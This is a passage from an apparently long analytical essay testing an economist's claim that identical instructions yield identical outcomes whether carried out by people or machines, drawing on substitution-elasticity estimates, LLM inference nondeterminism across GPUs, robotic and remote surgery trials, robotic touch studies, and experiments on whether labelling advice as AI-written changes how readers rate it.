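So doubling digital software gets the economy most of the way to the ceiling of 22 per cent. If hardware also stays at its average, the paper's other parameters imply that even unlimited digital software would raise output by only about 12 per cent. Growiec doesn't offer this as a forecast for AI, because the ceiling applies only under partial automation.

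The calibration also implies a change in relative income that can be compared with other data. Digital software grew by an average of 4.8 per cent a year and human cognitive work by 2.8 per cent, so the ratio of software to cognitive work rose about 2.7-fold over the period. At an elasticity of 0.36, income from digital software must then have fallen by more than four-fifths relative to income from cognitive work.

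That is hard to reconcile with *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper on measuring AI in national accounts. It finds that software capital's share of American income has been rising, sharply since 2017. The comparison is rough, because much of the rise took place in the industries that produce software and the paper defines software more narrowly than Growiec does. But the two measures move in opposite directions, which suggests that either the elasticity of 0.36 is too low or the Brookings software series is wrong.

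Growiec and colleagues report that digital software contributed less to growth from the mid-2000s, and they speculate that this was a lull before AI-driven automation. However, an elasticity of 0.36 would tend to produce such a decline anyway, because the formula gives an input less weight as it becomes more plentiful.

### Equipment and education

Economists have estimated related elasticities directly, though with different categories. The best-known estimates come from *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues, 2000). The wages of educated American workers had risen relative to everyone else's, even as educated workers became more numerous. The paper argues that this happened because equipment had become cheaper and better, and because it replaced less educated workers more easily than educated ones.

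For 1963 to 1992, they put the elasticity of substitution at 1.67 between equipment and unskilled labour and 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour. *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021) extended the data to 2019 and got 1.76 and 0.76. Both papers chose the parameters that best tracked, year by year, labour's share of income, the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers, and the returns on equipment and buildings. The Brookings figures are not estimates in this sense.

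The pattern loosely resembles Growiec's, in that machines substitute for one kind of work and complement another. But both papers define skill by education, which doesn't separate cognitive work from physical work. A clerk without a degree who adds up invoices does cognitive work that a spreadsheet can replace, while a surgeon has years of education and works with her hands. The later paper's "equipment" category is also mixed, because it includes intellectual property products and therefore software.

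Even for unskilled labour, the estimates are far from the perfect substitution that Growiec and colleagues assume for physical work. At an elasticity of 1.76, halving the price of equipment relative to wages raises the ratio of equipment to unskilled labour about 3.4-fold. If the two were perfect substitutes, a much smaller price change could move all the work from one to the other. Growiec could fairly reply that unskilled jobs still involve plenty of judgment, which his framework counts as software, but in that case the estimates neither contradict nor support his assumption.

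In a harder test, Ohanian and colleagues used the parameters that fitted the data up to 1992 to predict the following decades. The model predicted the rise in educated workers' relative wages well until the mid-2010s. But it also predicted that labour's share of income would rise from an average of about 69 per cent to 78 per cent by 2019, and the share actually fell. With an elasticity of 0.67, the enormous growth in the stock of equipment should have made skilled workers much more valuable than it did.

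That failure is why the estimate for skilled labour rose when they included the newer data. They suggest that equipment may have begun to replace skilled workers, and mention AI and machine learning as examples. This is a conjecture, since the model has no data on which jobs machines took over. Their alternative measure of labour's share, which subtracts depreciation and shows no clear decline, gives it some support. On that measure, the elasticity for skilled labour also rose by about 0.1, from 0.62 to 0.72, so the falling labour share can't be the whole explanation.

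National averages also hide large differences between industries. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the same model separately for 53 American industries from 1988 to 2018. In 44 of them, equipment was more complementary to skilled than to unskilled labour. His parameters for equipment and skilled labour, converted into elasticities, range from about 0.3 to practically infinite. The top value is the highest the model allows, so it may reflect that limit rather than the data. But even without the extremes, a figure like 0.76 may describe few industries.

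### Capital against labour as a whole

Most of the literature treats workers as a single group and estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of one that many economic models use for convenience.

Gechert and colleagues argue that this average is much too high, mainly because of publication bias. Noisy data produce some estimates that are far too high and others that are far too low. If researchers and journals prefer positive, statistically significant results, they publish only the high estimates. The least precise published estimates then tend to be the largest, and the studies they reviewed show this pattern. Correcting for publication bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to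 studies that compare industries instead of countries, and that use information on firms' demand for capital, lowers it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 estimates for the United States and put the long-run elasticity at 0.45 to 0.87. They attribute the disagreement among earlier studies mainly to how researchers modelled technical progress, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that these modelling choices have little systematic effect on the estimates. The two teams also disagree to some extent about the right value, but both reject an elasticity of one and classify capital and labour as complements.

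Growiec's framework would predict this result for the industrial era, when capital and labour nearly coincided with hardware and software. The result gives less support to his figure of 0.83 for hardware and software, which is near the top of one range and well above the other. Many other theories also predict that capital and labour are complements, so the result doesn't favour his over the others.

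These low elasticities are consistent with machines having replaced many people, because an elasticity measures how firms respond to prices, given what machines can do at the time. Before automatic telephone exchanges, cheaper switchboards could not connect calls without operators, so an economist would have measured a low elasticity. Automatic exchanges then connected calls without operators. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, described earlier, this change is a move in the threshold $I$, which can happen even if the economy's measured elasticity stays below one throughout.

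Gechert and colleagues point out that cheaper capital raises labour's share of income when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, so cheaper machines alone can't explain why that share has fallen. Machines taking over new tasks can explain it, as can several causes unrelated to automation, such as growing concentration within industries.

### What is known about AI

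No estimate so far measures the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of AI on developing economies, makes this elasticity its central parameter and notes that the available estimates concern traditional capital. *AI and jobs* (2025), a literature review, argues that an economy-wide elasticity combines so many kinds of capital that economists can learn little from it about AI in any particular firm or sector. Some researchers have estimated elasticities for individual occupations by linking particular machines to the jobs that use them. The review criticizes even these estimates for treating substitution as a fixed property of technology, when it also depends on how employers organize work.

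*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives more direct evidence, though not an elasticity of substitution. It estimates the proportion of human labour that a trained model can replace in classification tasks. With two categories, the proportion rises from 80.4 per cent for a small-scale system to 91.1 per cent for a medium-scale one. With 500 categories, returns diminish quickly. A one per cent increase in training steps raises the proportion by about 0.54 per cent at small scale but only 0.11 per cent at medium scale.

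These figures suggest that partial automation might last because replacing the final few per cent of the labour may cost more than employing people to do it. Economy-wide data would then show people doing a step that a machine could have done at greater expense.

Measuring the elasticity for AI will be difficult even with more data, because nobody has a good price for AI. In the standard formula that Bontadini and colleagues use, with $\sigma$ as the elasticity:

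$$\%\,\text{change in}\;\frac{\text{AI income}}{\text{labour income}} \approx (\sigma - 1) \times \%\,\text{change in}\;\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of AI}}$$

Suppose AI's income rises by 5 per cent relative to labour's while wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the recorded price of AI. The estimated elasticity of substitution is then about 1.5. But if the recorded price does not reflect large improvements in AI's quality, the true change in relative prices might be 50 per cent, and the elasticity would be only about 1.1. If AI's relative income had fallen by 5 per cent instead, the same error would have turned a true elasticity of 0.9 into an estimate of 0.5. Missed quality improvements therefore make AI look like a stronger substitute or a stronger complement than it is.

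Bontadini and colleagues raise two more problems. A few companies do most of the investing in advanced AI, so national figures may mostly reflect how those companies combine capital and labour. Other firms must redesign their work before AI is much use to them, and until they do, the data will understate their eventual response to a lower price.

### One elasticity, two explanations

Even if economists overcame all these difficulties and established that the elasticity of substitution between human cognitive work and digital software was exactly 0.36, they wouldn't know whether the same-outcome claim was true.

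In one imaginary economy, a program's instructions have exactly the same effect as a person's, but programs can do only some cognitive tasks. Programs are cheap, so they do every task they can, and people do the rest, which accounts for 71 per cent of spending on cognitive work. The tasks depend on one another, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.36. In a second imaginary economy, programs can do something useful in every task, but their instructions have a different effect from people's. Every task therefore needs both programs and people, and the elasticity of substitution between them within each task is 0.36.

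The same-outcome claim is true in the first economy and false in the second, but total software follows the Brookings formula in both. With the same amounts of human work and digital software, the two economies produce the same output and pay the same wages. An economist could not tell them apart from national totals alone, no matter how many years the data covered.

Bontadini and colleagues distinguish the elasticity that measures how easily people and machines replace each other within a task from the one that measures how easily one task replaces another. Without data on individual tasks, researchers can recover only some combination of the two. If people and machines are perfect substitutes within tasks, the economy-wide figure reflects only how easily one task replaces another.

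Bontadini and colleagues regard perfect substitution within tasks as a very strong assumption. They also doubt that economists can separate tasks neatly, because combining tasks is itself a task, which managers often do. These doubts mean that Growiec can't simply attribute a low elasticity to the way tasks fit together, but they don't refute his claim.

A high elasticity would not be conclusive either. The estimate of 1.76 for equipment and unskilled labour shows that one can replace the other, as lorries replaced horses, but it does not show that their results are identical.

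To tell the two imaginary economies apart, researchers would have to look at individual tasks. If they gave a few of the programs' tasks back to people, nothing would change in the first economy, but the result in the second would depend on the mixture. They could also wait for programs to learn a new task, which would shift the first economy's weights of 0.71 and 0.29 even if nobody had bought more computers.

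### More code than software

Programming lets researchers measure different stages of a production process, because they can count both the code and the finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. A 180 per cent increase would mean that developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

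The obvious explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code, and take responsibility for releasing it. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, these other steps hold up the release even if the AI's code is as good as a person's, just as checking held up the translations.

A bottleneck doesn't fully explain the numbers, because a firm whose reviewers can handle only 30 per cent more code has little reason to keep producing 180 per cent more. Some of the extra code may be waiting in a queue, which would shrink or stop growing once managers noticed it. Developers may also be trying out more ideas and throwing most of them away, which is sensible when code takes little effort to write. Or the AI may need more code, and more corrections, to do the same job. In that case "coding activity" overstates the amount of useful software, and the quality of the machine's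 instructions is part of the problem.

The download figures suggest another explanation, which is that people have limited time for new software. Even a firm that had automated every step from idea to release would gain little from tripling its releases if nobody wanted the programs. Automating the remaining human steps wouldn't relieve a shortage of users. A release is also an uneven unit of output, since one may fix a typo and another may add a year's worth of features.

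So the gap is what Growiec would expect from partial automation, but human steps may not have caused it. Records of when each piece of code was written, reviewed and released would be better evidence. If human steps are the constraint, finished code should wait longer for review after developers adopt AI, and releases should rise most in projects that let programs test and approve changes. If demand is the constraint, automating approvals should have little effect on downloads.

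## Machine and clinical tests: the same instructions carried out by different bodies

Experiments can hold the instructions fixed while changing what carries them out, which isn't possible with national statistics. Researchers have tried this with computer chips, robot arms, surgeons and soft brushes. Growiec argues only that identical actions have identical outcomes, so different outcomes would refute him if the bodies did exactly the same thing, but not if they carried out the same instructions differently.

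### One program on different chips

The same language model often gives different answers to the same question on different chips, even though copies of a program are identical to the last character. This happens even under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) rather than drawing one at random.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

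$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, the computer has no room for a tenth next to a number with 21 digits, so the tenth disappears.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that language models commonly use. The next number this format can store after 1 is about 1.0078. If you add 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, you get 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If you add 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

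A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most of these models, split each sum into pieces, compute them simultaneously and combine the results. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard software splits the sum differently on different chips. NVIDIA's GPUs also contain special circuits for multiplying matrices, which round in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations.

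These differences are tiny and matter only when the two leading candidates for the next token are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another run gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so it continued with "have". The model bases each token on all the earlier ones, so the rest of the two answers could be quite different.

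Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is how many requests the model processes together. Two were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attempted 500 mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent of its answers differed somewhere between configurations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point. On a set of 30 harder competition problems, the standard deviation was about nine points, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems.

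Cooper and colleagues also found wide variation in wording when they ran three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 per cent of problems.

Even a single GPU can give different answers to the same question. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server may process a request together with other users' requests, and that the batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums. The answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, are the main reason nearly all online models give varying answers.

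Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and received 80 distinct versions of the reply. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

Whether the same-outcome claim holds here depends partly on what counts as the outcome. The same program produces different text on different chips, but it solves nearly the same share of problems. That average can hide differences that matter to individual clients, because each client receives only one answer, which may be right on one chip and wrong on another.

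### Making the chips agree

The chips performed different actions because the program called for a sum without specifying the order of the additions, and each chip's software used its own order. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the additions in the model's largest calculations and uses only arithmetic whose rounding follows a published standard. With ReproFuse, all three types of GPU produced results identical in every bit in seven test calculations. With the usual routines, even at higher precision than bfloat16, none of the seven calculations matched on all three.

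Across twelve combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to a single token, and then to a part of the model where they hadn't fixed the order of the additions. The near-complete match strongly supports the claim about actions, though few people would have expected the same arithmetic to give two answers.

They also warn that one model's template inserts the current date into every prompt, so runs on different days start from different instructions. In one comparison, this raised the apparent disagreement between GPUs from zero to as much as 37.6 per cent, which anyone who missed the date would have wrongly attributed to the chips.

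Making output identical slows inference. The table combines measurements by Yuan and colleagues and by Cooper and colleagues with an overall slowdown reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models.

| Method | What can still differ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic throughout | 2.2% of answers in one test | About twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
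| LayerCast (16-bit storage, 32-bit arithmetic) | Up to 0.51% of problems across three types of GPU | About a third less memory than full 32-bit |
| Routines that add in the same order at every batch size | Answers on different types of GPU | Matrix multiplication about 20% slower; about 34% overhead overall |
| ReproFuse (same order on all three types of GPU) | One problem in one of twelve tests | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

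More precision makes disagreements rarer but doesn't rule them out. In Cooper and colleagues' data, about one token in a hundred is close to a tie, and cutting the rounding error tenfold cuts the number of changed tokens about tenfold. Only fixing the order of the calculations removes the cause. A bank that has to reproduce a model's exact reply for an auditor may think this worth paying for. Most customers have little reason to pay for it, because they want a correct answer and don't mind how it is worded.

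### Faulty processor cores

In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described processor cores that occasionally miscalculate without any error message. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core made a mistake when encrypting data and exactly reversed it when decrypting, so the data looked fine on that core but decrypted to gibberish on any other.

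The instructions were complete and identical in this case, but the faulty core performed a different action. This doesn't contradict the same-outcome claim, but it does make Growiec's definitions somewhat awkward. He counts a more precise tool as better software, so by his definitions a faulty core has worse software even though every line of its program is correct. So some of what Growiec calls software is in the physical chip, and copying a program to another machine doesn't copy that part.

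### Moving a program to another robot

A robot arm can fail in the same way without being broken. An arm's repeatability is how closely it returns to the same point, and its accuracy is how closely it reaches the point its program specifies. Industrial arms are usually much more repeatable than accurate, because two arms of the same model never have exactly the same dimensions. If one joint is a tenth of a degree out, the tool ends up about 1.7 millimetres off at a reach of one metre. That error is small enough for stacking boxes but could ruin a precise weld, so engineers calibrate each arm or adjust its program.

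A surgeon normally operates the da Vinci surgical robot from a console. According to *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)* (2024), the robot's joint sensors are too imprecise to give a consistent position for the tool. Programs that learned from those positions often failed, but they did better with relative commands, which specify a movement from the tool's current position.

The same program can now also control robots with quite different bodies. Bo Ai and colleagues, in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), trained walking programs on about 1,000 simulated robots. Training on more kinds of body improved performance on unfamiliar ones. The best program controlled two real robots, one with four legs and one with two, without further training. Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could use a humanoid robot to perform tasks it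 had learned only on a pair of table-mounted arms. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't mean every task transfers.

A four-legged robot and a humanoid can both cross a room, but with different movements. The successful transfers therefore resemble the replacement of horses by lorries, which served the same purpose through different actions. The failures occurred because two bodies moved differently in response to the same command. Neither result shows what happens when the actions are identical.

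These tests bear on how Growiec combines his inputs. His formula groups physical action separately from instructions, so the rate at which programs can replace human thought doesn't depend on whether people or machines do the physical work. But the formula doesn't account for software that only works with particular hardware, which is common. The control program for a welding robot is useless to a workshop that has only human welders, and a program tuned to one robot arm is less useful on another. Programs that can control many kinds of body are less dependent on particular hardware, so if the results from 2025 hold up more widely, the formula should become a better approximation.

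### Surgery from another city

In remote surgery, the surgeon sits at a console in one hospital and controls a robot in another. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, report what they describe as the first randomised trial of remote surgery. They assigned 72 patients in five Chinese hospitals to remote or on-site robotic surgery for a kidney tumour or prostate cancer. The hospitals were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres apart, and a signal took 20 to 48 milliseconds, on average, to travel there and back.

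Nine patients withdrew. Among the rest, all 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 on-site ones. The one failure happened when equipment crushed a cable before the patient was under anaesthetic, so it was unrelated to surgical skill. The operation succeeded three days later.

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count remote surgery as no worse if its success rate was less than 10 percentage points lower. After adjustment, they estimated that the rate was 2 points higher, with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. They found no clear differences in blood loss, complications or early recovery.

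However, the trial was small. A method that fails 9 per cent of the time would have no failures in about one in 20 trials of this size (32 operations). The surgical teams also judged success themselves, using criteria set in advance, and they knew which patients were having remote surgery.

The trial tests whether a surgeon's presence in the room adds anything beyond the commands that the console transmits. It doesn't compare people with machines, because a human surgeon gave the instructions and a robot carried them out in both groups. For these operations, the surgeon's presence seems to add little, at least when assistants and a nurse are beside the patient and a local surgeon is ready to take over at a second console. The trial doesn't test whether the operations would go equally well without those people.

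Not all patients were indifferent to how their surgery was done. Nine withdrew, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made surgical robots and in remote surgery. Most of the nine chose the da Vinci robot instead. Five had been due to have on-site surgery, so distance can't have been the only concern.

### Surgery with and without a robot

Other trials compare a surgeon working through a robot with a surgeon holding the instruments. *Open Versus Robot-assisted Kidney Transplantation in Adults with End-stage Kidney Disease (ORAKTx)* (2026) is the first randomised trial to do so for kidney transplants. It did not meet its main goal, though patients in the robot group had fewer complications. The trial was unblinded and enrolled a modest number of patients at a single hospital, so the finding about complications needs confirmation.

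Two larger trials compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery for rectal cancer. In the ROLARR trial (2017), which had 471 patients, surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1 per cent of robotic operations and 12.2 per cent of ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of robotic surgery was clearer in the REAL trial (2025), which had more than 1,000 patients in China. Within three years, the cancer had returned in or near the same place in 1.6 per cent of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0 per cent after ordinary keyhole.

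The advantage in the REAL trial does not contradict the same-outcome claim, because the same intention leads to different cuts when the surgeon uses the robot. The robot's instruments bend at the tip like a wrist, and it can filter out tremor and turn a large movement of the surgeon's hand into a small one at the tool. In Growiec's terms, the robot contributes software as well as hardware, because its program alters the surgeon's commands before the arms carry them out. Equal results would not support the claim either, since two different ways of removing a tumour can work equally well.

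### The same robot driven by a program

A reverse design keeps the robot and changes who controls it. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a program that controls a da Vinci robot during gallbladder removal. A planner uses camera images to choose the next step or a correction, which it puts into words such as "move right arm to the right", and a second model turns those words into movements. In tests on eight previously unseen gallbladders outside the body, the program succeeded on all eight without a person taking control.

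*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the program learned from about 17 hours of recordings in which people operated the robot on tissue from 34 pigs. It performed the 17 steps of clipping and cutting, which are only part of the operation, and paused for people to load clips and change tools. In a preliminary comparison, it moved the robot less and more smoothly than an expert surgeon did, but took nearly 41 per cent longer. The comparison used instruments modified to make the motions of clipping and cutting without damaging the tissue, so that the surgeon and the program could work on the same gallbladders.

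The surgeon and the program each chose their own movements, so the instructions were not the same. The experiment tests the coverage condition, which is whether a machine can supply instructions good enough for the task. Eight successes out of eight are encouraging, but a program that succeeds only 69 per cent of the time would achieve that in about one in 20 sets of eight. None of the gallbladders bled or moved with a patient's breathing. People still changed the tools, so even the steps the program performed were only partly automated.

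To test the same-outcome claim with this robot, researchers would have to record a surgeon's commands and have a computer send the same commands to the robot from the same starting position. They couldn't reuse a gallbladder after cutting it, but they could use two artificial ones made from the same mould. The outcomes would almost certainly match, because the motors would receive the same signals. Real tissue varies and shifts, so a recording would soon go wrong, and useful instructions have to include what to do when the tissue moves. That is why SRT-H issues a new instruction every three seconds.

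Later research has moved towards programs that assist a surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated robots that learned from demonstrations to follow a surgeon's suture, and concluded that such help is feasible. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) made a more informative comparison, in which the same surgeon worked in simulated operations with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants at three levels of skill. The most skilled had long worked with that surgeon, which matters because a machine might match a competent stranger and still be worse than a colleague who knows what the surgeon will want next.

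These systems are well ahead of what hospitals use. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026.

### Touch by hand and by machine

Touch is a harder test of the claim about actions than surgery under anaesthetic, because someone whose arm is being stroked can react to who is doing it, which an anaesthetised patient can't.

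Triscoli, Olausson and colleagues (2013), in *CT-optimized skin stroking delivered by hand or robot is comparable*, stroked the forearms of 31 people with a soft brush, held sometimes by a robot and sometimes by an experimenter. To match the strokes, the robot and the experimenter used identical brushes, and when the experimenter was stroking, the robot moved through the air alongside to set the speed. Participants wore headphones and glasses that hid the source, and only in the second half of the experiment did they know whether a person or the robot was stroking them.

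They rated pleasantness from −10 to 10 and intensity from 0 to 10. The table shows the average ratings at 3 centimetres per second, the speed people found most pleasant and roughly that of a caress.

| | By hand | By robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, source unknown | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Pleasantness, source known | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Intensity, source unknown | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Intensity, source known | 4.2 | 3.6 |

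Triscoli and colleagues found no overall difference in pleasantness between hand and robot, whether or not people knew the source. But ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of around 3 points, so an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference.

Strokes by hand did feel more intense at the two slower speeds, most likely because the person's hand moved the brush slightly differently. The experimenter judged the force by watching the bristles bend, and Triscoli and colleagues note that a robot keeps a constant force more precisely over several seconds. Participants' beliefs about whether a person or a robot was stroking them can't explain the difference, because it also appeared when they didn't know. Since the strokes probably weren't identical, the difference probably doesn't contradict the same-outcome claim.

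Human and robot strokes are harder to match without a brush. In *Modulation of the post-auricular reflex in response to social and CT-optimal touch* (2025), researchers practised stroking with one finger while following videos of a robot, then used a countdown and counted their strokes during the experiment. Even so, participants felt skin in one condition and foam in the other. *Simulating the psychological and neural effects of affective touch with soft robotics* (2024) used a soft device that imitates the speed, warmth and pressure of a human caress. Stroking speed affected participants' ratings and brain activity whether the touch came from the device, a hand or a hand-held brush. So at least part of the response depends on speed, which a machine can reproduce.

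A stroke on the arm can feel pleasant without improving health. In *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health benefits of touch interventions* (2024), Julian Packheiser and colleagues combined 137 studies that compared massage, holding and other kinds of touch with no touch. The researchers measured the benefit in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that people who received touch did, on average, half a standard deviation better than people who didn't.

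| Outcome | Touch by a person | Touch by an object or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) |
| Mental health | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) |

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. For physical outcomes such as pain, touch by a person and touch by an object worked about equally well, although the estimate for objects is imprecise. For mental-health outcomes such as anxiety and depression, touch by a person worked better.

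The mental-health gap is the best evidence so far that the source of a physical action matters, but it is weak evidence against Growiec because nobody matched the actions. The objects included items such as weighted blankets, which don't do the same thing as a masseur. The human and non-human figures also come mostly from separate studies, with different participants and treatments. A masseur may talk, listen and adjust to the person, all of which Growiec would count as software.

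Knowledge of the source could also explain the gap. Someone with depression may benefit from knowing that another person has taken the trouble to hold their hand, which a machine making the same movements couldn't provide. Triscoli and colleagues found no such effect on pleasantness, but they tested brief brush strokes on young adults, mostly students, rather than weeks of treatment on people who were unwell. A decisive trial would give patients the same course of touch from a hidden person or machine, and separately vary which one they believed was touching them.

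## Controlled experiments: the same words attributed to a person or to a machine

Written messages from a person and a machine are easier to match than strokes on the arm. Researchers can show everyone the same text and change only the source label, which is what they tell readers, truthfully or not, about who or what wrote it. If identical wording is the standard for a match, a difference in outcome counts against the same-outcome claim. This applies only to instructions that people carry out, because a robot arm makes the same cut whoever is said to have written its program.

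*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* also describes two other designs that are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, researchers compare texts by people with texts by AI without naming the source. This tests how well AI writes, so it bears on the coverage condition. In the second, researchers label each text with its true source, so a difference could come from either the writing or the label.

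Growiec's claim is about results, such as whether a patient gets better, but most of these experiments measure readers' opinions of a text.

### Medical advice

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two online experiments, one with 1,050 people from about 60 countries and the other with 1,230 people representative of the British population. Participants read four short exchanges in which someone asked a medical question, such as how to quit smoking, and received an answer. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. A label attributed the answers to "a licensed medical doctor", "an AI-supported chatbot", or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

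In the first experiment, readers rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathic when it was attributed to a doctor rather than a chatbot. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the chatbot group about 58 per cent of the time. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand. The second experiment produced the same pattern, and readers were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice when it was attributed to a chatbot.

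Reis and colleagues measured behaviour with one button, which saved a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. In the doctor group 19.3 per cent clicked it, against 18.5 per cent in the chatbot group, a difference of about three people. The margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Saving a link also shows curiosity about a service rather than a decision to follow its advice, and the participants were judging advice given to somebody else.

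The ratings for the chatbot with a doctor's revisions were no better than those for the chatbot alone. This is harder to explain, because a doctor's check ought to reassure anyone worried about a chatbot's mistakes. Readers may have assumed that the doctor only skimmed the answers, or they may dislike AI in medicine.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some support to the idea of a general dislike of AI. Its 1,276 participants rated a doctor who used AI only for administration as less competent than one with no mention of AI (3.71 points versus 3.85) and were less willing to make an appointment, even though administrative software has little to do with skill at diagnosis. But participants judged a doctor, not a piece of advice, so the result is only indirect evidence about instructions.

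A later experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), also found that people thought advice more credible and more worth taking when it came from a nurse than from an AI. However, the source mattered less than whether the advice fitted what they already expected.

These experiments are informative only if researchers assign the labels at random. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), mental health clinicians guessed who had written pieces of psychological advice. They did no better than chance, yet gave higher ratings to the advice they believed an expert had written. That could be a bias towards experts, but clinicians may also have guessed that an expert wrote a text because they liked it.

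### Emotional support

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied the writer of a reply and its label independently. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a written reply from another participant or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Each reply had a label attributing it to a person or to Bing Chat, regardless of which had written it.

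A Korean course on experiments and statistics, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyses their public data on 455 people. The table shows differences in average ratings, on scales up to 7. The last column is the writing's effect minus the label's effect. It estimates how an AI reply compares with a person's when both are labelled truthfully.

| | Gain from a human label | Gain from AI's writing | AI's reply against a person's, truthful labels |
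|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Found the reply accurate | 0.32 | 0.69 | +0.37 |
| Felt that the responder understood | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Felt connected to the responder | 0.93 | 0.64 | −0.29 |

The AI label lowered ratings of a person's words as much as ratings of Bing Chat's, so readers were reacting to the label rather than to signs of machine writing in the text. The label reduced feeling heard by about half a standard deviation, a larger effect than any that Reis and colleagues found.

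The same-outcome claim fails here when the wording is identical. But Bing Chat wrote better replies than the other participants, and with truthful labels this nearly made up for the loss caused by the AI label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* likewise reports that people in this experiment felt equally heard by Bing Chat and by the other participants when the labels were accurate. A program could therefore replace a stranger's written sympathy with little loss to the reader.

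Ratings are also better evidence here than in medicine, because a comforting message is meant to make someone feel understood, and only that person can say whether it did.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies in which 6,282 people rated replies that were all written by AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI also gave lower ratings.

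Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these studies with 272 people. Each described a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute for a reply that they were told an AI or another participant was writing. Labeling the reply as human raised its empathy rating by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The human label clearly raised ratings of how far the responder shared the participant's feelings and cared, but its effect on ratings of how well the responder understood could have been due to chance.

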